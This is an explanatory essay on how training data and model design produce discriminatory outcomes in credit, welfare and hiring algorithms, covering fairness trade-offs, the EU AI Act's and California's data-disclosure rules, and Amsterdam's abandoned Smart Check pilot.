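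A model trained on underwriters' decisions can appear excellent just by agreeing with them. Barocas notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that training data serve as the "ground truth", so a model that learns from tainted decisions performs well on standard tests. Explaining its output would show how it imitates the underwriters, but not whether their decisions were right. The attorney general's office also alleges that some of Earnest's refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons, because employees had to choose from a menu that did not always include the real one.

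### Bias, variance and noise

Once investigators have found that a model makes more mistakes about one group, they need to know what would help. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the difference in error between two groups into three parts:

$$\bar\Gamma=\bigl|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\bigr|$$

Here 0 and 1 are the groups, *N* is noise, *B* is bias and *V* is variance, each averaged over a group's members.

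Bias is used here in its narrow statistical sense, which does not imply prejudice. It is the error a model makes because its form does not match the pattern in the data, as when a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve. A more flexible model can reduce this error.

Variance is the error that comes from which cases happened to be in the training data. Rotterdam's 52 young people are a likely source of it, since a different 52 might have produced quite different scores for young people. The remedy is to collect more cases from that group.

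Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the features available. If a lender's records contain little about how group B's members manage their money, adding thousands more such records will not help much, and the lender has to measure something new. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if noise differs between the groups, no model can be expected to have equal errors for both unless it uses further information or has more bias or variance. Without new information, the lender could equalise the errors only by making worse predictions for some people than it otherwise could.

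Someone with the training data can investigate variance by retraining the model on different samples and seeing how much its predictions change. An explanation of a single trained model cannot show this. Separating bias from noise is harder because both are defined by comparison with the best possible model, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that this model is typically unavailable.

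The method also assumes that the label is the right thing to predict. In the care programme, the cost predictions are exactly right for everyone, so noise, bias and variance are all zero in both groups. The formula therefore gives a gap of zero, even though group B's patients have to be twice as ill to get in.

### From a suspicious feature to its history

An explanation can reveal a suspicious feature, as the formula did in the invented example of the lender in the port, and investigators can then look into that feature's history. Suppose feature attributions show that postcode lowers many applicants' credit scores. In the United States, decades of segregation limited some neighbourhoods' access to credit, insurance and good schools, which left residents poorer and more likely to have defaulted. The attributions don't include this history, but they give investigators a reason to ask what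 caused those defaults.

Used this way, an attribution provides evidence for further inquiry, mainly to developers and auditors. Advising an applicant to move to a better postcode would make them responsible for a problem they did not create. A developer can instead ask what postcode stands for in the model, which other features reflect the same history, and whether the lender could measure ability to repay more directly.

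Data alone rarely settle such causal questions, as Popoola and Sheppard argued about a lender's records. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) therefore recommends adding experiments and knowledge of the setting.

In the care programme, the hospital's records show that group B's patients cost less per condition, but not whether this is because they cannot get treatment or because they do not want it. To explain the real-world gap, Obermeyer and colleagues had to draw on other research, including a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

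### Can algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with proper records, discrimination by an algorithm should be easier to prove than discrimination by a person. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better than another. Nobody can rerun the manager's decision to see how a different candidate or a different past would have changed it.

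Their argument depends on distinguishing the "trainer", which learns from past cases, from the "screener", the model it produces. People make the important choices before the trainer runs. A police force that wants good officers might train a model to predict arrests or rapport with the community, and these two models would select different recruits. If the force has kept its data and its stated objective, an investigator can see which outcome it chose, ask whether that choice was reasonable, and train another model to predict a different outcome.

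Kleinberg and colleagues maintain that any discrimination by the screener comes from the choice of outcome, the choice of features or the training procedure, which includes the selection of past cases. Any disparity that these choices do not account for reflects differences in people's circumstances outside the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment with three labels shows how well this can work. They changed one choice, held the others fixed and measured how many more Black patients reached the highest-risk group. (Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both papers.)

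Inspection could also make it safer to let a model use a protected characteristic. Doing so can sometimes narrow the gap between groups, as with the tenants on short leases in the port. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters in which teachers underrate Black students. A model can correct for this only if its inputs include each applicant's race.

Kleinberg and colleagues go too far in treating the screener as a mechanical result of the earlier choices, since the same data can produce many equally accurate models. They propose to catch a dishonest developer by checking whether someone else can train a clearly more accurate model. But a developer who picked, from the equally accurate models, the one that was worst for group B would pass this check. To catch this, an auditor would have to train a range of models and see whether some had a smaller gap between the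 groups.

Stored data also cannot establish why somebody made a choice. A hospital's files may prove that it chose cost as the label but not show whether it did so for convenience or to keep certain patients out, and that motive matters for disparate treatment. In the Earnest case, investigators based their allegations on internal messages as well as the models.

The objection that some people are missing from the records is weaker, because Kleinberg and colleagues compare algorithms with human decision-makers. A manager who had seen only the firm's badly chosen female employees would probably underrate women too, and would leave no dataset from which anyone could tell how few women the firm had employed.

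This argument holds only if companies and public bodies must store the data and the objective and open them to examination. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so often that their operators may keep no copy of the data behind a particular decision. Access is rare even where the records exist. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities during its first investigation, and only Rotterdam released its model and code.

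## What must developers disclose about training data?

A lender can describe its training data without releasing a single borrower's record. A useful description covers where the data came from, how the lender selected them, how it defined the label, whom the data leave out, what errors it knows about and what it built the model for. The invented lender might write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Our own loan accounts, 2019 to 2024 |
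| Sampling | 10,000 applicants whom our staff approved; we do not know whether the people we refused would have repaid |
| Label | "Default" means a payment more than 90 days late within two years |
| Missing groups | Only 40 borrowers had moved three times or more |
| Known errors | Until 2021 our software counted a renamed street as a house move |
| Intended use | Loans of up to €10,000, not mortgages or the screening of tenants |

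Suppose eight of the 40 frequent movers defaulted. That is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%. The lender's staff had also approved all 40, perhaps for other strengths, so these borrowers may not resemble the frequent movers the lender turned away. The refused applicant, who has moved three times, could therefore argue that the lender has little evidence for penalising a third move. Someone whose town renamed their street would know to check whether their file counts the change as a move.

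### Datasheets for datasets

The practice goes back to "Datasheets for Datasets", a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They wanted every dataset to come with something like the sheet that states the conditions under which an electronic component works. Creators would answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who maintains it. Some answers would help anyone looking for bias, such as how many people of each age or sex the data include and which uses the creators advise against. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped writing them would make creators think about their choices.

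Developers document their datasets unevenly. In 2024 Yang, Liang and Zou published an analysis of 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a description with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. Developers wrote least in the section on using the data responsibly, where they are supposed to discuss biases and limitations.

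Those figures concern datasets that their owners chose to publish. Banks rarely publish their loan files, and cities rarely publish their fraud investigations, so the figures are little guide to how well these organisations document their data. The largest AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was one of the subjects on which they disclosed least. The academic researchers who compiled the index had changed some of their criteria, so greater secrecy does not explain the whole drop. When disclosure is voluntary, the developers with the worst data have the least reason to describe that data.

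### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or select job applicants, to document much of what a datasheet contains. Its list of required technical documentation uses the word "datasheets". Article 10 sets standards for the data themselves, and most of its duties correspond to a fault that investigators have found in a real system or that is easy to imagine in the invented lender's system.

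| The provider must | A fault this could catch |
|---|---|
| Address its design choices, the data's origin and, for personal data, why somebody first collected them | Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already chosen to investigate |
| Address how it labelled, cleaned and combined the data | Rotterdam's label did not separate honest mistakes from fraud |
| State what it assumes the data measure | An American care algorithm used cost to stand in for illness |
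| Assess whether it has enough suitable data, and identify gaps and how to fill them | Rotterdam had data on only 52 people under 27 |
| Examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against them | Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol |
| Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | The lender's data count renamed streets as moves |
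| Take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system | The lender trains on borrowers in the capital and uses the model in the port |

These duties require a provider to consider the relevant questions, but do not always require it to answer them correctly. The maker of the care algorithm could have sincerely written that cost measures the need for care, and satisfied an inattentive regulator. Nobody yet knows how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently representative". European standards bodies were supposed to define this, and lawmakers cited the bodies' delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

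Parliament voted for the postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies Article 10 to uses such as credit, hiring and welfare from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Under the exemption for systems already on the market, which may also limit Article 86, a single unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2029 whose provider has never had to comply with Article 10. A significant change of design would end the exemption, but it is unclear whether retraining the same software on new data would count as one.

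### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Somebody had to know each applicant's group to discover that group B's approval rate in the port was only 0.57 times group A's. The GDPR forbids organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This rule protects people from misuse of their data, but a lender that obeys it by never recording ethnicity cannot check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group.

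The conflict does not usually arise for sex or age discrimination. Neither sex nor age is among the GDPR's special categories, so lenders can usually use data they already hold to compare how they treat men and women, or young and old people. The Finnish lender that treated men less favourably than women could have discovered this without special permission.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 4a, an exception for using special categories of personal data to test for bias. It replaces a narrower exception that covered only providers of high-risk systems. According to the amendment's preamble, bias can also come from what deployers do and from systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that assess permit applications. Article 4a therefore also covers deployers and the providers of other systems and models. It already applies, so providers can lawfully run these tests before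 Article 10 requires them to.

An organisation may use sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonyms protect the data.
- Only authorised staff bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
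- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records state why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

For example, the invented lender might first compare approval rates between neighbourhoods, using census figures on where each ethnic group lives. If the neighbourhoods were too mixed for this to work, it could ask past applicants about their ethnicity and store the answers under code numbers, apart from the loan files. It would then calculate the ratio, change the model and delete the answers. Article 4a allows the lender to ask but does not oblige anyone to reply, and those who replied might differ from those who did not.

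The Commission had proposed the looser test of necessity. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council both raised it to strict necessity, which the EU's data protection authorities had also recommended, according to the National Law Review. The case for strictness is that a list of borrowers by ethnicity or illness could do serious harm if it leaked or if the lender used it for something else. But strictness could discourage testing for bias, because a lender that collects too much sensitive data breaks the GDPR, while Article 4a states that this wider permission "does not create any obligation" for deployers to test.

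Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but a company that sells one scoring model across Europe may not know how often group B's tenants in the port move. The lender there deals with the applicants, so it could find the gap in approval rates, but Article 4a only permits it to check and does not require it to.

The conditions also make a test hard for outsiders to check. The lender could publish the ratio of 0.57, since that reveals nobody's ethnicity. But the ban on access by other parties, read literally, would stop it from giving independent researchers the underlying data, and nobody could repeat the calculation once the data were deleted.

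### Public summaries

The AI Act requires one public disclosure about training data. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers public datasets, licensed material, user data and synthetic data. Providers must also name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken from each (smaller companies can name fewer).

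According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. A newspaper, for example, can look for its own domain in the summary's list of websites. The list is much less useful to a job applicant rejected by a language model, because it does not show how those websites portray women or which groups hardly appear on them. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document their methods for detecting biases in the data, which is more useful for investigating discrimination, but this documentation goes into a technical file for the EU's AI Office and national authorities rather than into the public summary.

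California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their training data on their websites. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022, including free ones, with exceptions mainly for security, aviation and defence. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the twelve topics developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them.

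The statute also requires developers to describe the types of labels in any labelled data. Of the twelve topics, this is the most promising for exposing bias, because the label caused the bias in the American care algorithm. But AB 2013 covers only systems that generate content such as text or images, so the developer of a model that predicts medical costs or loan defaults does not have to disclose anything about it under this law.

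The published summaries are very general. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI also names only broad groups. The statute has no penalties of its own, though California could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates its freedom of speech. California replies that the summaries are factual product information which helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from. The Open Markets Institute, which supports the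 state in court, likewise says that basic disclosures can help to identify bias.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and at the hearing on 18 November an appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

Both sides exaggerate how much the summaries reveal. Neither a rival nor somebody looking for bias would learn much from the phrase "public internet data". Karvonen and Marks found bias in language models' hiring decisions by changing the names on CVs, and nobody could have predicted the result from a list of sources.

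Readers also have no way to check a summary. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used so few. The plaintiffs could at least challenge the list in court.

### Who can reach the evidence?

| Disclosure | Who can see it | What it could reveal about bias |
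|---|---|---|
| Voluntary datasheet | Whoever the developer chooses | Potentially everything in the lender's example |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Regulators, and public equality bodies through them | Origin, selection and labelling of the data, and known gaps |
| Instructions for a high-risk system | The deployer | Where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups |
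| Records under Article 4a | The data protection authority | Why the organisation needed sensitive data |
| EU summary of training content | The public | Sources, but not who is missing |
| Technical file on a general-purpose model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Methods for detecting biases |
| AB 2013 summary | The public | Sources and types of label, for generative AI only |

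None of these documents goes specifically to the person affected. A tenant from group B who suspects the lender in the port of discrimination can ask for their own data and an explanation, but has to rely on someone with more power to examine the training data. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and datasets, but the Act does not entitle the tenant to see what the authority finds.

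Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether equality law was broken, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Private organisations, such as those that helped the Uber drivers, do not have these rights.

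The tenant could also go to court. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU equality law did not entitle a rejected job applicant to see the employer's information about the person it had hired. But a national court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether there are grounds to presume discrimination. If the court presumes discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. A refusal to disclose can therefore count against an organisation, though a lender that gives an uninformative explanation has not refused to disclose anything.

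For now, even regulators can learn very little from the technical documentation, because providers do not have to write it until December 2027 and many existing systems will be exempt after that. Once the duty applies, providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but the Act's record-keeping rule does not mention the training data. An investigator may therefore find a careful description of a dataset that the provider has since deleted.

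## Does correcting the data make decisions fair?

Suppose a lender's data contain no errors, and the label records whether someone would repay, which is exactly what the lender wants to know. Its model gives each applicant either a high score or a low one. In each of two groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would repay a loan. The lender approves only the high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
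|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all approved | 50 (40 would repay) | 25 (20 would repay) |
| Low scorers, all refused | 50 (10 would repay) | 75 (15 would repay) |
| Good payers refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Defaulters approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

A good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. Group B has fewer high scorers, so a larger share of its good payers have low scores, and the lender cannot tell them apart from low scorers who would default.

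The lender could equalise the share of good payers it refuses, which is 20% in group A and 43% in group B, by approving 40 of group B's low scorers at random. Eight of them would repay, so the lender would refuse only 7 of group B's 35 good payers, or 20%. But the other 32 would default, which would hurt both them and the lender, and low scorers in group A with the same chance of repaying would still be refused. The lender could also equalise the rates by refusing about 14 of group A's high scorers, but that wouldn't help anybody in group B.

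The conflict follows from counting the approved people who repay in two ways:

$$\text{approval rate}\times\text{share of approved who repay}=\text{share who would repay}\times\text{share of good payers approved}$$

Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group A, the lender approves 50 people, of whom 80% repay, so it approves 40 of the 50 good payers, or 80%. In group B, it approves 25 people, of whom 80% repay, so it approves 20 of the 35 good payers, or 57%. If a better model let the lender approve 35 people in group B, with 80% still repaying, it would refuse 20% of good payers in both groups. But it would approve 20% of group A's defaulters and only 11% of group B's. The repayment rate among approved applicants, the share of good payers refused and the share of defaulters approved can all be equal across the groups only if the groups repay at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

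American courts have faced this problem with COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest. Narayanan (2025) recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error* that the newsroom ProPublica found the tool's rate of false alarms was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Yet COMPAS met another standard, calibration, which requires a score to indicate the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

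A lender that treats applicants with the same score the same way can say that nobody's group affected its decision. An applicant in group B who was refused but would have repaid can answer that they were twice as likely to be wrongly refused as a good payer in the other group. More accurate records cannot settle this dispute, because both sides already have the facts right and disagree about which kind of equality matters.

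Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts: a real difference in outcomes, a difference in how inaccurately the label measures those outcomes, and a difference in how inaccurately the model estimates the label. Better data can reduce the last two. In the error-free example, the average predicted chance of repaying is 50% in group A and 35% in group B, and the whole 15-point gap is a real difference. Closing it would require changing the circumstances that make group B less able to repay.

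### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried combining a readable model with corrected data. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which caseworkers pick out those that need investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. Investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated.

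The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable kind of additive model. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out postcodes because they could act as a proxy for ethnicity. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age too, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered an algorithm disproportionate.

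The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on about a year of recent applications. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of how it treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
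| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The two groups also differed in how many applicants counted as worth investigating, so no imperfect model could have closed all four gaps. A poor model can often improve on several measures at once, though, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to conclude that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

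The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

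### Reweighting the records

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and caseworkers labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. A common method gives each case the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where *g* is the group, *y* is the label and each *P* is a share of the training data. Each of the 40 Western cases then counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western ones as 0.83, so both sets count as 50. The applicants whom caseworkers cleared get the reverse weights. In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating. Amsterdam's weights pushed in the same directions.

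If prejudiced caseworkers caused the original difference, reweighting removes some of the prejudice. But if the non-Western applicants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in their second language, reweighting makes the predictions less accurate. The records include the labels but not the reasons for them, so the city had to decide how to treat the difference without knowing its cause.

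In tests, the repair almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially, and men still fared worse than women. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

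Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. A developer could add weights for these groups too, but each further division leaves fewer past cases in each group for the model to learn from.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the original model. Smart Check also flagged more applicants for investigation than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating.

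The model flagged too many applicants, probably because cases worth investigating were far more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants, which would have made its scores too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and wrongly flagged 80, a rate 22% higher among 800 women would mean 98 wrong flags, and a difference of 18 could easily arise by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that when groups are small, audits often mistake this kind of noise for discrimination. The results also depended on human judgement, because a flag counted as wrong only if staff decided the application did not need investigating. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, they would have confirmed more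 of the flags against those applicants, and the model would have looked fairer to that group than it was.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

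Because Smart Check was readable, the council could object to particular features, and journalists could build an imaginary applicant and see how the model would score them. But the pilot's gaps depended on who applied that summer and which applicants had made mistakes, and no one could learn this from the model. The repaired data didn't show it either, because the city had balanced only past cases. The public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

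### Leaving the data alone

Amsterdam changed its model's training data. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue that a planner who cares about equity should instead train the most accurate model possible, even on biased data, and change how they use its predictions.

One of their examples is an employer that wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group but has only biased performance reviews to learn from. Suppose managers rate workers from group B 10 points lower than equally productive workers from group A. A model trained on these reviews predicts a rating of 70 for an applicant from group A and 65 for one from group B. An employer that knows about the bias adds 10 points to the second prediction and hires the applicant from group B. If it had discarded the reviews, it would have lost information about who is most productive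 within each group.

The planner may also value good outcomes more highly in one group than in another. If there are only so many places, the best rule is to select everyone for whom

$$\psi_g\,\hat\theta>c$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the corrected prediction, *ψ*<sub>g</sub> is the weight the planner gives to outcomes in group *g*, and *c* is the cut-off at which the places run out, so a group with a higher weight gets a lower threshold. In the error-free example, suppose the lender can make only 75 loans. It would prefer a low scorer from group B to a high scorer from group A only if it valued a repaid loan in group B more than four times as much as one in group A, since 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The formula makes the lender's value judgement explicit, but doesn't determine whether four times is too much.

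Rambachan and colleagues prove that the planner should ignore the training data only if they think the recorded outcome carries no information about the real one. This result counters the idea that biased data are useless, but it relies on demanding assumptions. Everyone must agree on which outcome matters, and people did not agree in the case of the American care algorithm that predicted costs. The planner must also have a view about how the records are biased, but they can't tell from the reviews whether the managers' penalty is 10 points or 5.

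Finally, the planner must be free to use each person's group and set different thresholds. American credit law generally forbids this as disparate treatment, and Amsterdam had deliberately left nationality out of its model's inputs. Reweighting needed applicants' nationality only during training, a practical advantage over the economists' solution. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) adds that leaving out a protected characteristic may even make predictions more accurate when the data are biased. A model given each worker's group can learn the managers' 10-point penalty exactly, but without that input it can learn the penalty only through proxies.

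Rambachan and colleagues also consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. They would let firms use any feature that helps predict the outcome, provided the firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule in full. A regulator could then make all firms facing the same facts apply the same rule. This would eliminate discrimination in their theoretical market, where they assume that people with the same features have the same average outcomes in both groups. No current law requires such complete disclosure, so we can conclude little from this result about what firms should be allowed to do without it.

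### When biased decisions favour their victims

Correcting data can go wrong even when everyone agrees that the people who produced them were prejudiced. For example, judges might release white defendants whose risk of missing their court date is below 40%, but Black defendants only if their risk is below 30%. The records show what happened only to those released. Among them, Black defendants turn up more reliably because the judges held them to a stricter standard. A model trained on these records will tend to rate Black defendants as safer.

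In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They show that, in their model, the more prejudiced the judges are, the more the algorithm favours the group they dislike. A developer who adjusted the data on the assumption that it was unfair to Black defendants would be correcting in the wrong direction.

The result holds only if judges act on dislike and notice things about defendants that the records omit. It also concerns only who gets into the data. If the label is biased, as arrest records can be, the reversal may not occur. The opposite can also happen, as with the manager who, among women, hired only those who had done badly at interview, so that the firm's records made women look less able. A developer therefore has to know how people entered the records before deciding which way to correct them.

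### Bias from the design of the model

Hooker argues in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that choices about a model's design can create or worsen bias regardless of the data. One such choice is how long to train the model. A model usually learns common patterns before rare ones, so a developer who stops training early may get a model that works well for most people and badly for a small group.

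Differential privacy is a set of techniques that add random noise so that nobody can learn much about one person from the model. Suppose a lender adds noise that can change any count by up to five. If 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary borrowers defaulted, the noise makes no practical difference. But if 8 of 40 frequent movers defaulted, the noisy count could be anything from 3 to 13, which puts their default rate between 8% and 33%. The same privacy protection therefore makes the lender's estimates much less accurate for frequent movers than for ordinary borrowers.

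Both problems would shrink if the lender had records of 4,000 frequent movers, but the lender has to know which groups to look for. *Bias in the Machine* summarises Hooker's argument that a data fix requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will lead to harm and to have them reliably labelled throughout the data. Developers rarely meet either condition, and even when they do, a model may still find proxies for those characteristics. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) likewise locates bias at several stages, including data gathering, algorithm design and model building.

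These conditions are hardest to meet for large language models. Amsterdam could reweight 3,400 cases because it knew each person's nationality and the result of each investigation. A web page has no such labels. It may mention several groups or none, and it has no recorded outcome that could be right or wrong. Removing pages that contain insults would also remove pages where the people insulted describe what happened to them. Comparing different weights also requires retraining the model many times, which a city can do with a 15-feature model but which is far too expensive for a leading language model.

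Developers may also misjudge the direction of the bias. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested on CVs favoured Black candidates and women. A developer who expected the opposite bias and added training text favourable to those groups might have widened the gaps. The gaps also depended on details of the prompt, which developers could not fully anticipate when choosing training text. *Bias in the Machine* cites research that found that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its task, can intensify bias, so even a carefully selected dataset might not be enough.

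Better data have clearly improved performance on narrower tasks, such as facial recognition. Facial recognition programs made more mistakes with darker faces, partly because their training images contained too few of them, and Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that adding such images improved the results. Developers knew which group was underrepresented, could collect more examples and agreed on what counted as a correct answer. Developers of credit or welfare models seldom have all three advantages.

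### Should the system exist?

How companies obtained those extra faces is part of the case against relying on better data. Prospect reports an allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. In Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that any proposal to fix a sorting algorithm with "more data" invites more surveillance. For instance, the lender in the error-free example could try to find the 15 good payers among group B's low scorers by reading their bank statements and tracking their phones. It would wrongly refuse fewer good payers, but all 75 low scorers would have to give up their privacy.

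Making a system more accurate can cause harm. If police use facial recognition mainly to watch Black neighbourhoods, a program that recognises Black faces better makes that surveillance more effective. Pasquale quotes Alondra Nelson, then president of the Social Science Research Council, who struggled to see why anyone would want this. The legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum therefore first ask, "Which systems really deserve to be built?", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability*.

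Narayanan argues that even if COMPAS had no racial gap, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed. Narayanan cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that the researchers concluded no existing tool can pick out defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Correcting the training data for race would not answer that objection.

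Some tools may not work at all. A German broadcaster found that adding a bookshelf to the background of a video greatly raised the score that software for assessing job applicants gave the same person. Narayanan says that companies selling such tools advertise the bias audits they have passed, but he has found none that allowed an independent check of whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that chose applicants at random would select about the same share of every group, so passing an audit of selection rates is no evidence that a tool works.

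The structural critics are right that a debate about data can take the system's purpose for granted. Amsterdam's council made this point, and the city kept refining the model for another year. But a city that refuses to build a system still has to make the decisions some other way. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told Pulitzer Center that this was also a decision. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

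Data can sometimes be improved without more surveillance. Amsterdam reweighted records it already held, and it reduced the number of features after the council objected. Being missing from the data can also be a disadvantage. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All* describes a phone app that reported potholes to a city. Fewer people in poorer areas had smartphones, so the app undercounted the potholes there. Those residents would have gained from being better represented, whereas someone under police surveillance might not. The paper makes a strong case for diverse data but describes how to collect them as an unsolved problem.

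Pasquale, quoted in Boing Boing, thinks reformers and abolitionists mostly help each other for now, because resistance to new systems gives reformers time to fix them. Narayanan finds the question of which systems to build vital but "somewhat blunt", and wants researchers to compare a model with other uses of the same money. A welfare office might do more good by accepting more applicants than by predicting more precisely who is neediest. An Amsterdam councillor similarly argued that Smart Check's budget could have paid for staff to talk to people in person.

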